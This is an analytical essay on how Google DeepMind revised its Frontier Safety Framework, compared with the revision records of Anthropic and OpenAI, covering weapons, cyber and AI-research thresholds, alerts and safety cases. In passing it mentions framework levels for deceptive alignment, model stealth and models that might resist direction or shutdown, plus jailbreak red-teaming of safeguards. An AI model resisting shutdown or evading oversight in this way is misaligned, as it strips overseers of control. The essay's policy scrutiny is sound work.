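The reported results for CBRN weapons also have a gap. A model close to the critical level might well have passed the tracked level beneath it, since the tracked level covers help with less harmful attacks. Google's report on Argon assesses the tracked level separately, but the passage Zvi quotes names only the critical one. Google could remove most of this confusion by giving every level one of four results: below alert, at alert, possibly reached, or reached. Its report on Gemini 3 Pro already describes a formal label for the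 third, "cannot rule out being at the CCL".

### What Google did after the alerts

Version 2.0 required a response plan after an alert. The Deep Think card doesn't include a document by that name, but it describes much of what such a plan would contain for CBRN weapons.

Google and outside experts worked out which steps of an attack were essential and too difficult for someone with few resources. Google then added safeguards to stop Deep Think from helping with those steps, and limited how many requests a user could make. An automated system flagged possible misuse, and people, including weapons experts, checked what it flagged. Google could disable the accounts of serious offenders. Red teams tried to jailbreak the safeguards. Google also said its security for the model's weights already met RAND's level 2, which is recommended for a model at the critical level.

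Finally, Google wrote an internal safety case, which its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed before the launch. Version 2.0 called for a safety case when a model had reached a critical level, but Google wrote this one when it couldn't rule that out. This supports Shah and Farquhar's claim that the framework got people to prepare early. The evidence is weaker because no one outside Google had seen the safety case, and the outside testers had only interim results when Deep Think launched.

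The card gives much less detail on the response to the cyber alert. Google said it had deployed mitigations and was testing "at a higher frequency", without saying how often. In February 2026, Google DeepMind wrote that it tested models at fixed intervals as well as after large jumps in ability. That is more than version 3.0 required, since Google had removed fixed intervals from the framework a year earlier. The card doesn't say how long the intervals are either.

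Google kept its CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution, even though the model was below the redefined alert threshold. But the redefinition removed Google's duty to draw up a response plan for CBRN weapons, and with it any obligation to keep the safeguards on the next model. The report on Gemini 3 Pro mentions no safety case and names no council, saying only that Google approved the launch through its "internal decision making processes".

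### Whether Gemini 3 Pro would have set off the old CBRN alert

It probably would have. Deep Think's alert rested mainly on the judgement of 15 experts, eight from Google and seven from outside, who acted out attacks with the model's help. They thought it was substantially more helpful than web search for some parts of an attack. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier models on LAB-Bench, a set of laboratory biology questions, and showed no significant change on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. It did at least as well as Deep Think on both.

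But the experts who tested Gemini 3 Pro found that it offered minimal help beyond the web, mostly by saving time. This milder result could be because Deep Think follows several lines of reasoning at once and Gemini 3 Pro doesn't. That explanation is less likely given the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google tested in Deep Think mode. Google found that it could give "highly accurate and actionable information" about these weapons, but it still stayed below the alert threshold.

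There are two other possible explanations for why stronger models caused less alarm. One is that Google had learned that such help matters less in practice than it seemed to. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google considered early results from a randomised trial run by Panoplia Laboratories, which compared novices using language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices using only the internet. The novices did physical laboratory work, so the trial could show whether good written answers lead to better laboratory results. Google calls the results a useful signal but doesn't report them.

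The other explanation is that the new definition made the alert harder to reach. Suppose Heron raises a small group's chance of killing 5,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 a year. That tenfold increase is surely the "substantial increase in ability" that the old definition required. If there are ten such groups, the expected number of extra deaths is 10 × 0.0009 × 5,000 = 45 a year. Whether Heron reaches the new level depends on whether Google counts 45 expected deaths a year as "severe scale", so the same test result could have set off the old alert but not the new one.

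Google implies, but does not state outright, that the standard for reaching the alert changed. It writes that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the alert "under the updated FSF", which it describes as better calibrated to real-world harm. It also says that it now assesses expected harm more directly, whereas it used to focus on what a model could do in isolation. Google does not say whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old alert, or whether Deep Think would have stayed below the new one.

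Google could have judged both models against both alerts, much as a company that changes an accounting rule usually restates the previous year's profits under the new rule so that investors can compare the two years. Google had already done most of the testing, so this would have taken little extra work, and it could have published the verdicts without revealing anything about how to make a weapon.

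### The cyber alert and the harder tests

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think reached the cyber alert threshold under version 2.0, and Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro still reached it under version 3.0, after the definition had changed. If Google rewrote the thresholds just to clear its two alerts, the rewrite cleared only one of them.

Google changed the evidence it used to show that a model was below the critical level. In August 2025, it could point out that Deep Think failed most of the hard tasks. That argument no longer worked for Gemini 3 Pro, which solved all but one. Google instead relied on 13 new tasks, none of which Gemini 3 Pro could finish. Each old task covers a single step, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. The new ones simulate a whole attack, in which the model has to explore a network and break in, then do both again.

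Google says it commissioned the new tasks because it expected the old ones to become too easy. This is good practice, because a test on which a model scores nearly full marks can't show how much better the next model is. Whole attacks are also closer to what Google is worried about. But a score of zero on them mainly shows that Gemini 3 Pro couldn't carry out an attack alone, whereas the old critical level was about helping people carry one out for a tenth of the cost.

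Suppose Heron can do six of the seven stages of an attack, and those six make up 92% of the cost. A criminal who hires a person for the last stage pays 8% of the old price, which is more than a tenfold saving. Heron would then reach the critical level in version 2.0, even though it would score zero on a test of complete attacks. Google's experts look at more than the final score, and Google says that partial automation can reduce the resources an attacker needs. But Google has not published an estimate of the saving, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Gemini 3 Pro was near version 2.0's tenfold threshold.

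Four models in a row set off the cyber alert over about 11 months, and Google found each time that the model was still some way below the critical level. This could be because Google set the alert cautiously low or because the critical level kept rising.

### Other explanations for the dates

The table sets each version against nearby model releases, summits and laws.

| Version | Since the previous version | Nearby models | Nearby summits and laws |
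|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (17 May 2024) | None | Gemini 1.5, which Google tested and judged safe | 4 days before the Seoul summit |
| 2.0 (4 February 2025) | 263 days | About 7 weeks before the launch of 2.5 Pro | The week before the French summit |
| 3.0 (22 September 2025) | 230 days | 52 days after Deep Think, 57 days before 3 Pro | 74 days after the European Union's Code of Practice, 7 days before California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 |
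| 3.1 (17 April 2026) | 207 days | 57 days after 3.1 Pro, 166 days before Argon | 106 days after Senate Bill 53 took effect |

Google published version 3.0 shortly after Deep Think and shortly before Gemini 3 Pro, almost exactly midway between them. This timing means little, because the two models came out 109 days apart, so any date between them is within 55 days of one or the other.

The date of version 3.0 also fits Google's usual interval between revisions. If Google had waited as long after version 2.0 as it did between versions 3.0 and 3.1, version 3.0 would have appeared on 30 August 2025. Using the interval between versions 1.0 and 2.0 instead gives 25 October. Both dates fall between Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, so the timing doesn't show whether Google was escaping an alert or was simply due for an update.

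The changes themselves are more informative than their dates. In version 3.0, Google also weakened the stealth levels, added manipulation, and reworded the AI research levels, where Deep Think was below the alert threshold. This looks like a general rewrite, which Google didn't need just to remove a single alert. But a general rewrite could also make a change to one threshold less noticeable.

The summits explain the dates of the first two versions well, because companies like to have something to announce at such events. But version 1.0 already met the deadline set at Seoul, so the deadline doesn't explain why Google replaced it with version 2.0, let alone why it removed the testing interval. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 came seven and fourteen months after the French summit, too late for that summit to explain either version.

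European rules are the best explanation for much of version 3.0. The Deep Think card referred to severe harm from "powerful capabilities", but seven weeks later version 3.0 referred to severe risks from "high-impact capabilities", the term the European Union's AI Act uses to identify the most capable general-purpose models. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies must assess, and Google added it to the framework that September. Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro also refers to its "systemic risk assessment", another phrase from European law.

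These rules don't explain every change. A tenfold cut in the cost of an attack would have been an acceptable way to define a risk tier under the code. Google could have kept that figure while adding manipulation and the new assessment process.

California's law is a less likely cause of the revisions. Google finished version 3.0 before the governor signed the bill, although it could have read the draft. Version 3.1 has the kind of governance detail that the law requires, but the law took effect on 1 January 2026, and a company working to that deadline would not have published it in mid-April.

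A yearly review is the weakest explanation for the revision dates, because none of the three gaps between versions lasted a year, and each was shorter than the one before. Some of the ideas in the revisions may still have come from Google's annual compliance check.

More than one of these explanations may be true. Google's lawyers might have needed a new version by the autumn because of the European rules, and its safety researchers might have used it to change an alert that had just gone off. Flynn and colleagues mention lessons from earlier versions as one source of the changes in version 3.0, which could include Deep Think's alert, but they don't name any test result.

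### The records that would settle it

Publication dates show when Google disclosed something, but it may have known much earlier. Google tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development, so it may have seen some of the results before it published version 3.0 of the framework in September. It may also have started testing Gemini 2.5 Pro before it published version 2.0 of the framework. The gaps in the table could therefore be too long, or the order of events could even be wrong.

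Dated drafts of the CBRN definition would help most. If Google's researchers wrote the new wording in May 2025, before Deep Think's alert, the alert can't have caused it. Google would also need to give the date each model first reached an alert, the old and new alert thresholds, and the verdict on each model under both. Comments on the drafts would show whether anyone warned that the new wording would remove the alert, and what answer they got.

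Drafting the new definition after the alert would not prove bad faith, because a false alarm is a good reason for a revision. It matters more whether Google cleared Deep Think under the old definition, concluded that the alert was too sensitive, and then rewrote the definition, or rewrote the definition first and used the new one to clear the model. Google says only that its "subsequent analysis" found the model to be below the critical level, without giving the date of that analysis or stating which definition it used.

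## How Google announced and explained the changes

Google has never published a full list of its changes to the framework. It announced the first three versions in blog posts, explained a few more changes in footnotes, and included its first list of changes in version 3.1. Readers can find many other changes only by comparing the versions line by line.

In version 1.0, Google promised to "publish substantive revisions as appropriate", which it has done, but it didn't promise to give reasons for them. Four days later, at the Seoul summit, it agreed to publicly explain changes to its approach. Dragan and colleagues had also written that they expected the framework to change as Google learned from using it, so readers could reasonably hope that later announcements would include what Google had learned.

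### Version 2.0: stronger security, and two footnotes

Google DeepMind presented version 2.0 as a move to "stronger security protocols". Its blog post listed three updates: a recommended security level for each critical capability level, a more consistent procedure for applying deployment safeguards, and an "industry leading" approach to deceptive alignment.

In the post, Google highlighted the high security it now recommended for models that can do AI research. It didn't mention that it recommended only RAND's level 2 for weapons and cyberattacks, which is weaker than almost every level on its 2024 scale. The word "stronger" therefore fits the security recommendations for AI research better than the others. Google also wrote more confidently about deceptive alignment in the post than in the document, where it called its method "one possible approach".

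Google didn't mention in the post that it had removed the autonomy domain. It gave two reasons for the removal in a footnote to the document. One was that the new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk. The other was that, according to its threat models (its accounts of how harm might come about), misuse of an autonomous model called for no extra deployment safeguards and for security at only about RAND's level 2.

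The reason about misuse matters more, because Google had defined autonomy as a misuse risk in 2024. It warned then that misuse of a model that could fund and copy itself might pose "large-magnitude risks" and be especially hard to contain. Less than nine months later, Google thought ordinary deployment safeguards were enough, without describing the threat models behind this conclusion. Google could be right, since a criminal with a self-copying model still has to get the copies to do something harmful, and the weapons and cyber levels would cover much of that. Version 2.0 recommended a security level for each of the remaining misuse levels, but for a self-copying model Google only remarked in the footnote that about level 2 would be adequate. Needing only level 2 security can't justify dropping a domain, because Google recommended the same level for weapons and cyberattacks and kept both.

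The framework's reasoning about misalignment became weaker over time. In version 3.0, Google made the levels meant to cover this risk "illustrative only", without reconsidering autonomy.

In another footnote, Google explains why it dropped the four deployment levels. It thought the new process was worth applying to every critical level, and believed that the process "extends naturally" to dangers that needed the old level 3, which meant preventing all access to the capability.

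The claim about level 3 holds for public releases, as Mowshowitz accepted, but level 3 also called for use inside Google to be highly restricted and monitored, and the new process didn't control internal use. Under the new rule, Google could have kept a model from the public but opened it to every engineer in the company. The footnote also doesn't explain why Google left out the limit on incidents that it would have set in advance under level 2.

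### Version 3.0: "sharpened" definitions

Flynn and colleagues called version 3.0 Google's "most comprehensive approach yet". They announced the manipulation level, further rules for models that can do AI research, and a more detailed account of how Google assesses risk.

In its post, Google covered the rewritten thresholds in one sentence, which said it had "sharpened" them to identify the threats that need the most rigorous treatment. The new definitions may be better at singling out those threats, but they are harder to check because Google removed the tenfold cut in the cost of a cyberattack and the example of doubled AI progress. Someone who read only the post would probably have assumed that the definitions had become more exact.

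Flynn and colleagues added that Google still applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level. This offers some reassurance about threats that no longer count as critical, such as mass attacks on poorly defended organisations. However, version 3.0 required neither a safety case nor an approval step for these safeguards.

The post and the document differ most on misalignment. Google said in the post that it had expanded the framework to deal with models that might resist being directed or shut down. In the document, it added this concern to the AI research levels but downgraded the two levels written specifically for misalignment. Google attributed the downgrade to the "nascency" of its approach. That isn't a sufficient reason, because Google also called research on harmful manipulation "nascent" in the document and still gave manipulation a recommended security level, a safety case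 and an approval step.

The document ends with a section called "Past Updates and Changes". It gives the dates of versions 1.0 and 2.0 and links to them, but lists no changes.

### Version 3.1: two sentences and a list

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls v3.1 the only version without a press release. It had no blog post of its own, but Google announced it by adding a two-sentence section to the September 2025 post, which it marked as updated on 17 April 2026. In that section, Google says that the tracked levels should help it spot less extreme risks sooner and that it has provided more detail on its risk management process.

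Google did not mention in those sentences that it had tightened security in the weapons, cyberattack and manipulation categories, which the GovAI reviewer counts as one of the two main changes. If Google had only wanted to look good, it would surely have mentioned this.

The list at the end of the document is much more useful. Google names six changes and says it added the new security level to protect against insiders and attackers other than states. But some entries are too general to show what changed. The part of the document covered by the entry on "more detail" about risk management contains two new rules, though Rijo treats that entry as editorial. One rule adds a condition before Google has to repeat a full assessment, and the other lets it skip the assessment for small private releases. The entry on misalignment mentions that Google merged it with AI research but not that Google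 removed the higher of the two stealth levels.

### A ledger of the main changes

The table sorts the main changes by where Google explained them. A plus sign marks changes that made the framework stricter or broader, a minus sign marks changes that made it looser or narrower, and ± marks mixed changes.

| Version | Announced and explained | Explained only in the document | Not explained |
|---|---|---|---|
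| 2.0 | Recommended security levels (+); one approval process with a safety case (+); section on deceptive alignment (+) | Autonomy removed (−); deployment levels removed (−); Google's adoption may depend on rivals (−) | Testing interval removed (−); expert biology level removed (−); pause softened (−); chemical, radiological and nuclear threats added (+); councils named (+) |
| 3.0 | Manipulation level (+); approval for large-scale internal use of AI research models (+); thresholds "sharpened" (±) | Stealth levels made illustrative (−); rivals' models count in release decisions (−); new assessment after a material gain (+) | Second cyber level removed (−); figures removed from thresholds (−); councils' names and approval of response plans removed (−); pause removed (−); dependence on rivals removed (+); approval for every outside release (+); yearly update (+) |
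| 3.1 | Tracked levels (+) | Security Level 2+ (+); misalignment merged with AI research (±) | Extra condition for repeating an assessment (−); exemption for small releases (−); yearly update became a yearly review (−); "for example" deleted from the conditions for accepting a risk (+) |

Of the seven changes in the first column, which Google announced, six made the framework stricter or broader and one was mixed. Of the 16 changes that Google left unexplained, ten made it looser or narrower and six made it stricter or broader. Someone else might split the changes differently and get other totals, but they would probably still find that most of the announced changes strengthened the framework and that most of the changes that weakened it went unexplained.

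This doesn't necessarily mean that Google was hiding anything. Most organisations fill their announcements with new features, and explaining a removal means admitting that the old rule was wrong or no longer worked. Google also left some improvements unexplained. In September 2025 it deleted the clause about rivals, which had drawn sarcastic criticism earlier that year, but didn't mention the deletion in the post. It also presented approval before outside launches as existing practice, although version 2.0 had required approval only for general release.

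The removals are harder to understand than some of the other unexplained changes, such as the addition of chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, which Google had said in 2024 it might add.

### Looking for the missing reasons

On the day Google released version 2.0, general counsel Tom Lue told Semafor that evaluations had to evolve along with the models. This is the closest Google came to explaining why it dropped the testing interval, but Lue was speaking about evaluations and safeguards in general and isn't quoted on the interval. He described new abilities that appear while a model is answering, but these don't explain why Google dropped the three-month schedule for fine-tuning. In a research paper that April, Google DeepMind still described the old way of setting the safety buffer as its current practice, so even some of Google's researchers may have missed the change.

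Google gives a hint about the expert biology level in version 3.0, where it describes people with low to medium resources as likely to gain the most from a model's help with weapons. If they are, it makes sense to set the main threshold with them in mind. But that doesn't address Google's original worry that experts might need only a little help to make an exceptionally harmful discovery.

Google may have removed the second cyber level, for attacks on weak targets, to limit the thresholds to the most critical threats. But in version 2.0 it had warned that thieves could use a stolen model to carry out such attacks "at scale", and in version 3.0 it didn't explain why this was no longer a critical concern.

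Google may have removed the councils' names from the framework because it was turning one laboratory's policy into a policy for the whole company. The GovAI reviewer noticed that version 3.1 refers to "Google" where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind", but Google had already made this change in version 3.0, when it also removed the councils' names. If the policy was becoming company-wide, the two Google DeepMind councils might no longer have been the right bodies to name. But Google also removed the name of the third, the Google Trust & Compliance Council, which sounds like a company-wide body.

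Google gave a reason for adding the clause on rivals but none for removing it. New legal duties are a plausible cause of the removal. Europe had published its code of practice two months earlier and California was about to pass its law, and a company can hardly make its compliance with a legal duty depend on what its competitors do. Google may also have been responding to its critics.

All of this is guesswork, which Google could have prevented by explaining each change in a sentence. It could have written, for instance, that it had dropped the sixfold rule because models now improve a great deal without extra training compute. Critics could then have responded to that reason directly, perhaps by asking why Google hadn't kept the rule as a minimum.

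### What reporters picked up

News coverage mostly followed the announcements. Semafor's article on version 2.0 came out on the morning of the release, included interviews, and described the new material on deceptive models, security and misuse. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025) appeared on the day version 3.0 was released and covered the points in Google's post in nearly the same order. Neither article mentioned any removals from the framework.

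iTnews went somewhat further into version 3.0. It reported the security level for models that automate AI research and Google's view that its security recommendations work only if the whole industry adopts them. It even told readers about something OpenAI had removed from its own framework, the check for persuasion before release, but it didn't mention anything Google had removed.

This is understandable, because a reporter with a few hours can summarise a post, but finding the removals meant comparing a 9-page document with a reorganised 16-page one. Mowshowitz, who wrote at length about version 2.0 later that month, did notice that the testing interval was gone. Rijo, who had five months and a list of changes for version 3.1, caught a small mismatch between the list and the text. A good change log would let more people check revisions this way, including the lawmakers who now refer to such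 frameworks.

### The archive

Google deserves credit for keeping the old versions public. Google DeepMind lists all four versions on one page with their dates, and versions 3.0 and 3.1 link to their predecessors. Without this archive, outsiders would find it much harder to discover the changes that Google didn't announce. Outside Google, the AI policy database AGORA also has an entry, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, that summarizes the first version and marks it as defunct.

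Version 2.0 also contains a list of corrections, whose only entry records that Google fixed a wrong link to its AI Principles on 21 March 2025. The correction is trivial, but logging it was good practice because it lets readers see that the archived copy differs slightly from the one Google published in February. The document does not list the changes from version 1.0, however, so readers cannot learn from it that Google had removed the testing interval.

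Google was less careful with the September 2025 blog post. On the day of release, SiliconANGLE quoted a sentence from it that began "This latest update to our Frontier Safety Framework represents". The sentence now begins "The Frontier Safety Framework represents". Unless SiliconANGLE misquoted it, Google reworded it later, probably to make the post fit version 3.1 as well. The change is harmless, but the only sign that Google may have altered the original wording is a general "updated" note at the top. Google could have avoided the problem by publishing a separate post for version 3.1.

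It has also become harder to know whom to ask about a change. In the first two versions Google named the people who developed the framework. In version 2.0 it also thanked seven outside organisations for their input, including METR, Redwood Research and GovAI. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 have no such list. The 2025 post mentions collaboration with experts in industry, academia and government but doesn't name them, so outsiders can't tell whether any of those experts saw the new thresholds before Google adopted them.

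### From "updated" to "reviewed"

In the first two versions, Google said only that it would review the framework periodically. In version 3.0, it wrote that the framework "will be updated at least once a year", or sooner if it had reason to think the framework was no longer adequate or the company wasn't following it. In version 3.1, Google changed "updated" to "reviewed". Google didn't include this edit in its list of changes, and the GovAI reviewer doesn't mention it.

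Read literally, the old wording required a new version by 22 September 2026, and Google met that deadline five months early with version 3.1. Under that wording, the next version would have been due by 17 April 2027. Now Google only has to complete a review by then, and it can leave the text unchanged.

The new wording is arguably more sensible. A rule that forces a company to rewrite its safety policy every year could produce changes for their own sake, and this framework has already changed often enough to be hard to follow. The new wording may also be closer to what Google always meant. Under version 3.0, Google would assess the framework and then decide whether it "may" update the thresholds, tests and safeguards, which already sounds like a review. The section in version 3.1 still has the heading "Updates" and refers to "the updated version", so Google may have corrected one word and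 missed the others.

Outsiders can see when Google publishes a new version, but a review can take place entirely inside the company. Google says corporate governance bodies will look at the result, but it doesn't promise to publish the findings or even announce that the review took place. If the text hasn't changed by the end of April 2027, nobody outside Google will be able to tell whether Google reviewed the framework and found it adequate or didn't review it. Google could remove the doubt by adding the date of the latest review to the page where it lists the four versions.

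## The revision records of Anthropic and OpenAI compared

Google's two closest rivals have also weakened rules they once presented as firm. Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, and in February 2026 it dropped its best-known promise. OpenAI published versions of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and April 2025, and has since added many safeguards, apparently without updating the document.

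### Anthropic's first two years

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy centred on a pledge, which version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm until safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Anthropic backed the pledge with AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of required controls that became stricter as models became more dangerous.

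In 2023 Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and to leave a sixfold buffer between a tested model and a dangerous one. Google used the same two numbers in the first version of its framework eight months later. In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy extended the testing interval to six months and replaced the fixed buffer with rough estimates of how much models would improve.

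Anthropic gave its reasons in the change log, which still appears at the end of its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026). It wrote that the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly, and that nobody could yet predict how large a buffer was needed. Google dropped the same two numbers less than four months later without giving a reason, though it may well have had the same experience.

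On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) also lists where it fell short of version 1.0. Its latest round of tests was three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as keeping the best of a model's several attempts, and Anthropic had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but outsiders have to take that on trust. Google published no comparable list when it replaced its own pilot version.

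Anthropic also changed its thresholds. In version 2.0, it turned the one for models that can copy themselves and survive unaided into a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. It had decided that this ability, at the level it first had in mind, didn't justify the ASL-3 controls. Google dropped its autonomy level four months later for a similar reason. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for AI research, and version 2.1, published in March 2025, added one for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Google's weapons level seems to exclude such programmes.

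Version 2.1 also dropped Anthropic's promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The change log mentions both promises, but the summary on the policy page mentions only the new one, so Anthropic, like Google, announced an addition more prominently than a removal.

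### The security change before Claude Opus 4

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. The edit was short, but it removed a group of attackers from the standard just before the company first had to meet it. Anthropic explained in its log that the weapons danger it had in mind arises when large numbers of people can use a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak that works on every request is more likely to cause this than a theft. It added that few employees could steal a model anyway, so leaving them out made little difference to the risk.

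This explanation has the same weakness as Google's case for modest security at the weapons level. An employee who published the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards.

The timing could be innocent, since a company about to apply a standard for the first time will read it closely and may find it too strict. Or Anthropic may have found that it couldn't protect the model against its own most skilled staff in time for the launch, and chosen to change the footnote rather than delay the model. The log doesn't show when Anthropic first considered the change, so an outsider can't tell which explanation is right.

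Google later moved in the opposite direction with Security Level 2+, which adds protection against insiders. Anthropic has also partly returned to the problem. It now plans to log all its critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders, by which it means both people and AI systems.

### The end of Anthropic's pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. It said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Google made a similar argument in version 2.0 of its framework.

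Anthropic now puts its plans in two columns, one for what it expects to do whatever its competitors do and one for what the whole industry should do to keep the risks low. It writes of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Stein-Perlman had advised companies to separate firm commitments from other expectations in roughly this way.

The remaining part of the pledge is in an appendix. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

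- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

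The first two conditions are hard to meet. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* summarises an essay in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic would therefore rarely have clear evidence that nobody was close behind. It would also rarely know enough about every competitor's safeguards to call them all strong. In the most likely case, with several companies close together and at least one of them careless, the appendix doesn't require Anthropic to delay.

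In return, Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals, which it calls public goals and not hard commitments, and it grades its own progress on them. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026. It tested the method against bug bounties it had run between April and September. Google never published a similar report on its aim of implementing its framework by early 2025.

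The other addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers Anthropic's public models and any internal models the company judges significantly riskier than earlier ones. In it, Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risks. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed in public, it must also publish an analysis within 30 days. Google has no such deadline for models it uses only internally.

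The reports may have handled one problem better than the old rule did. Under the previous policy, once a model could automate entry-level AI research, Anthropic had to explain how it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Scheduled reports don't depend on this judgement. Still, Anthropic could have added the reports and kept the pledge.

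Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy work, listed version 3 among the reasons to doubt the company, because it abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei answered with his own list of decisions, including delaying the Mythos model and filtering biology questions very aggressively. Zvi agreed that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these decisions. They are good evidence of how Anthropic behaves, but they don't address Calvin's complaint that it abandoned its commitments.

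The four updates since version 3.0 are smaller. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it may pause in cases the policy doesn't cover. Later that month, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its directors, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. In July, it committed to disclosing every redaction in a Risk Report, but narrowed guaranteed access to the full version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 staff. Version 3.4, from July, appears to be the latest. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found that the newest dated entry on the policy page in November was the August Risk Report.

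### Anthropic meets its own threshold

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research twice since version 3.0. A model meets the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The company also meets it if AI progress doubles in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the increase.

Anthropic gives an example of what it means for progress to double in speed. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so progress has doubled in speed when a single year brings an 81-fold gain. This is far more exact than Google's current wording, which gives no figure.

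In July 2026 Anthropic made the threshold harder to reach in one respect, by requiring the overall pace of AI progress to increase. Suppose AI capabilities rose by 10 points last year and would rise by only 4 this year without AI's help, because other sources of progress are contributing less. If AI's help brings the rise back to 10, progress is two and a half times as fast as it would have been but no faster than last year, so Anthropic does not count the threshold as met. It wants to identify the point at which AI progress becomes self-reinforcing, and a steady pace doesn't show that.

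The new wording took effect on 8 July. METR, which saw the unredacted Risk Report, considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, the public report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking Anthropic had not yet crossed it. The result is so close that small choices about the definition, such as the one Anthropic had made a week earlier, matter a great deal.

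Soon after adopting the new definition, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus on 10 November that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner notes that, in the company's view, its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold by itself, and that the filing does not name the future models or quantify the acceleration Anthropic expects. He found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom.

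Google has never declared that it has reached a critical level. After it redefined a threshold, it reported a lower reading. That reading may have been correct, but a company looks more honest when it redefines a threshold and then says it has met it.

The declaration also shows how much the lost pledge might have mattered. Version 2.2 had a similar threshold, for a dramatic acceleration in AI progress, and Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model that crossed such a threshold without the required safeguards. It dropped that promise eight and a half months before declaring that it had met the new threshold, and in November it was still "evaluating the implications". It's unclear whether the duties for highly capable models now apply, since Anthropic has not said that any particular model has crossed the threshold.

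Anthropic might have had the old safeguards ready in time. It also slowed down without the pledge. Later in November, Amodei announced that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and move more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Mathur reports that no incident had prompted the decision.

### OpenAI's second version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out how the company would track, forecast and protect against catastrophic risks. OpenAI said at the time that it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that in version 2, the company said it would consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the risk.

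The change in how OpenAI grades models is smaller than it sounds. In the beta, OpenAI graded a model's risk with the safeguards in place, so a highly capable model with excellent safeguards might have counted as medium. In version 2, it grades the model's capabilities and then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. But that judgement replaced the beta's simple limit on the remaining risk. Google made a similar change when it dropped the deployment level that would have set a limit on incidents in advance.

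OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer includes persuasion among its main areas, which are now biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its terms of service, by restricting the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying and by watching for violations after release. These measures could catch a campaign that breaks the rules, but they don't test how persuasive a model is before it launches. Google moved in the opposite direction five months later, when it added harmful manipulation to its framework.

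Version 2 of OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall level of risk doesn't increase, according to The Decoder. Fortune put it more starkly, writing that OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the situation had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google's comparisons with competitors carry no such requirement to tell the public.

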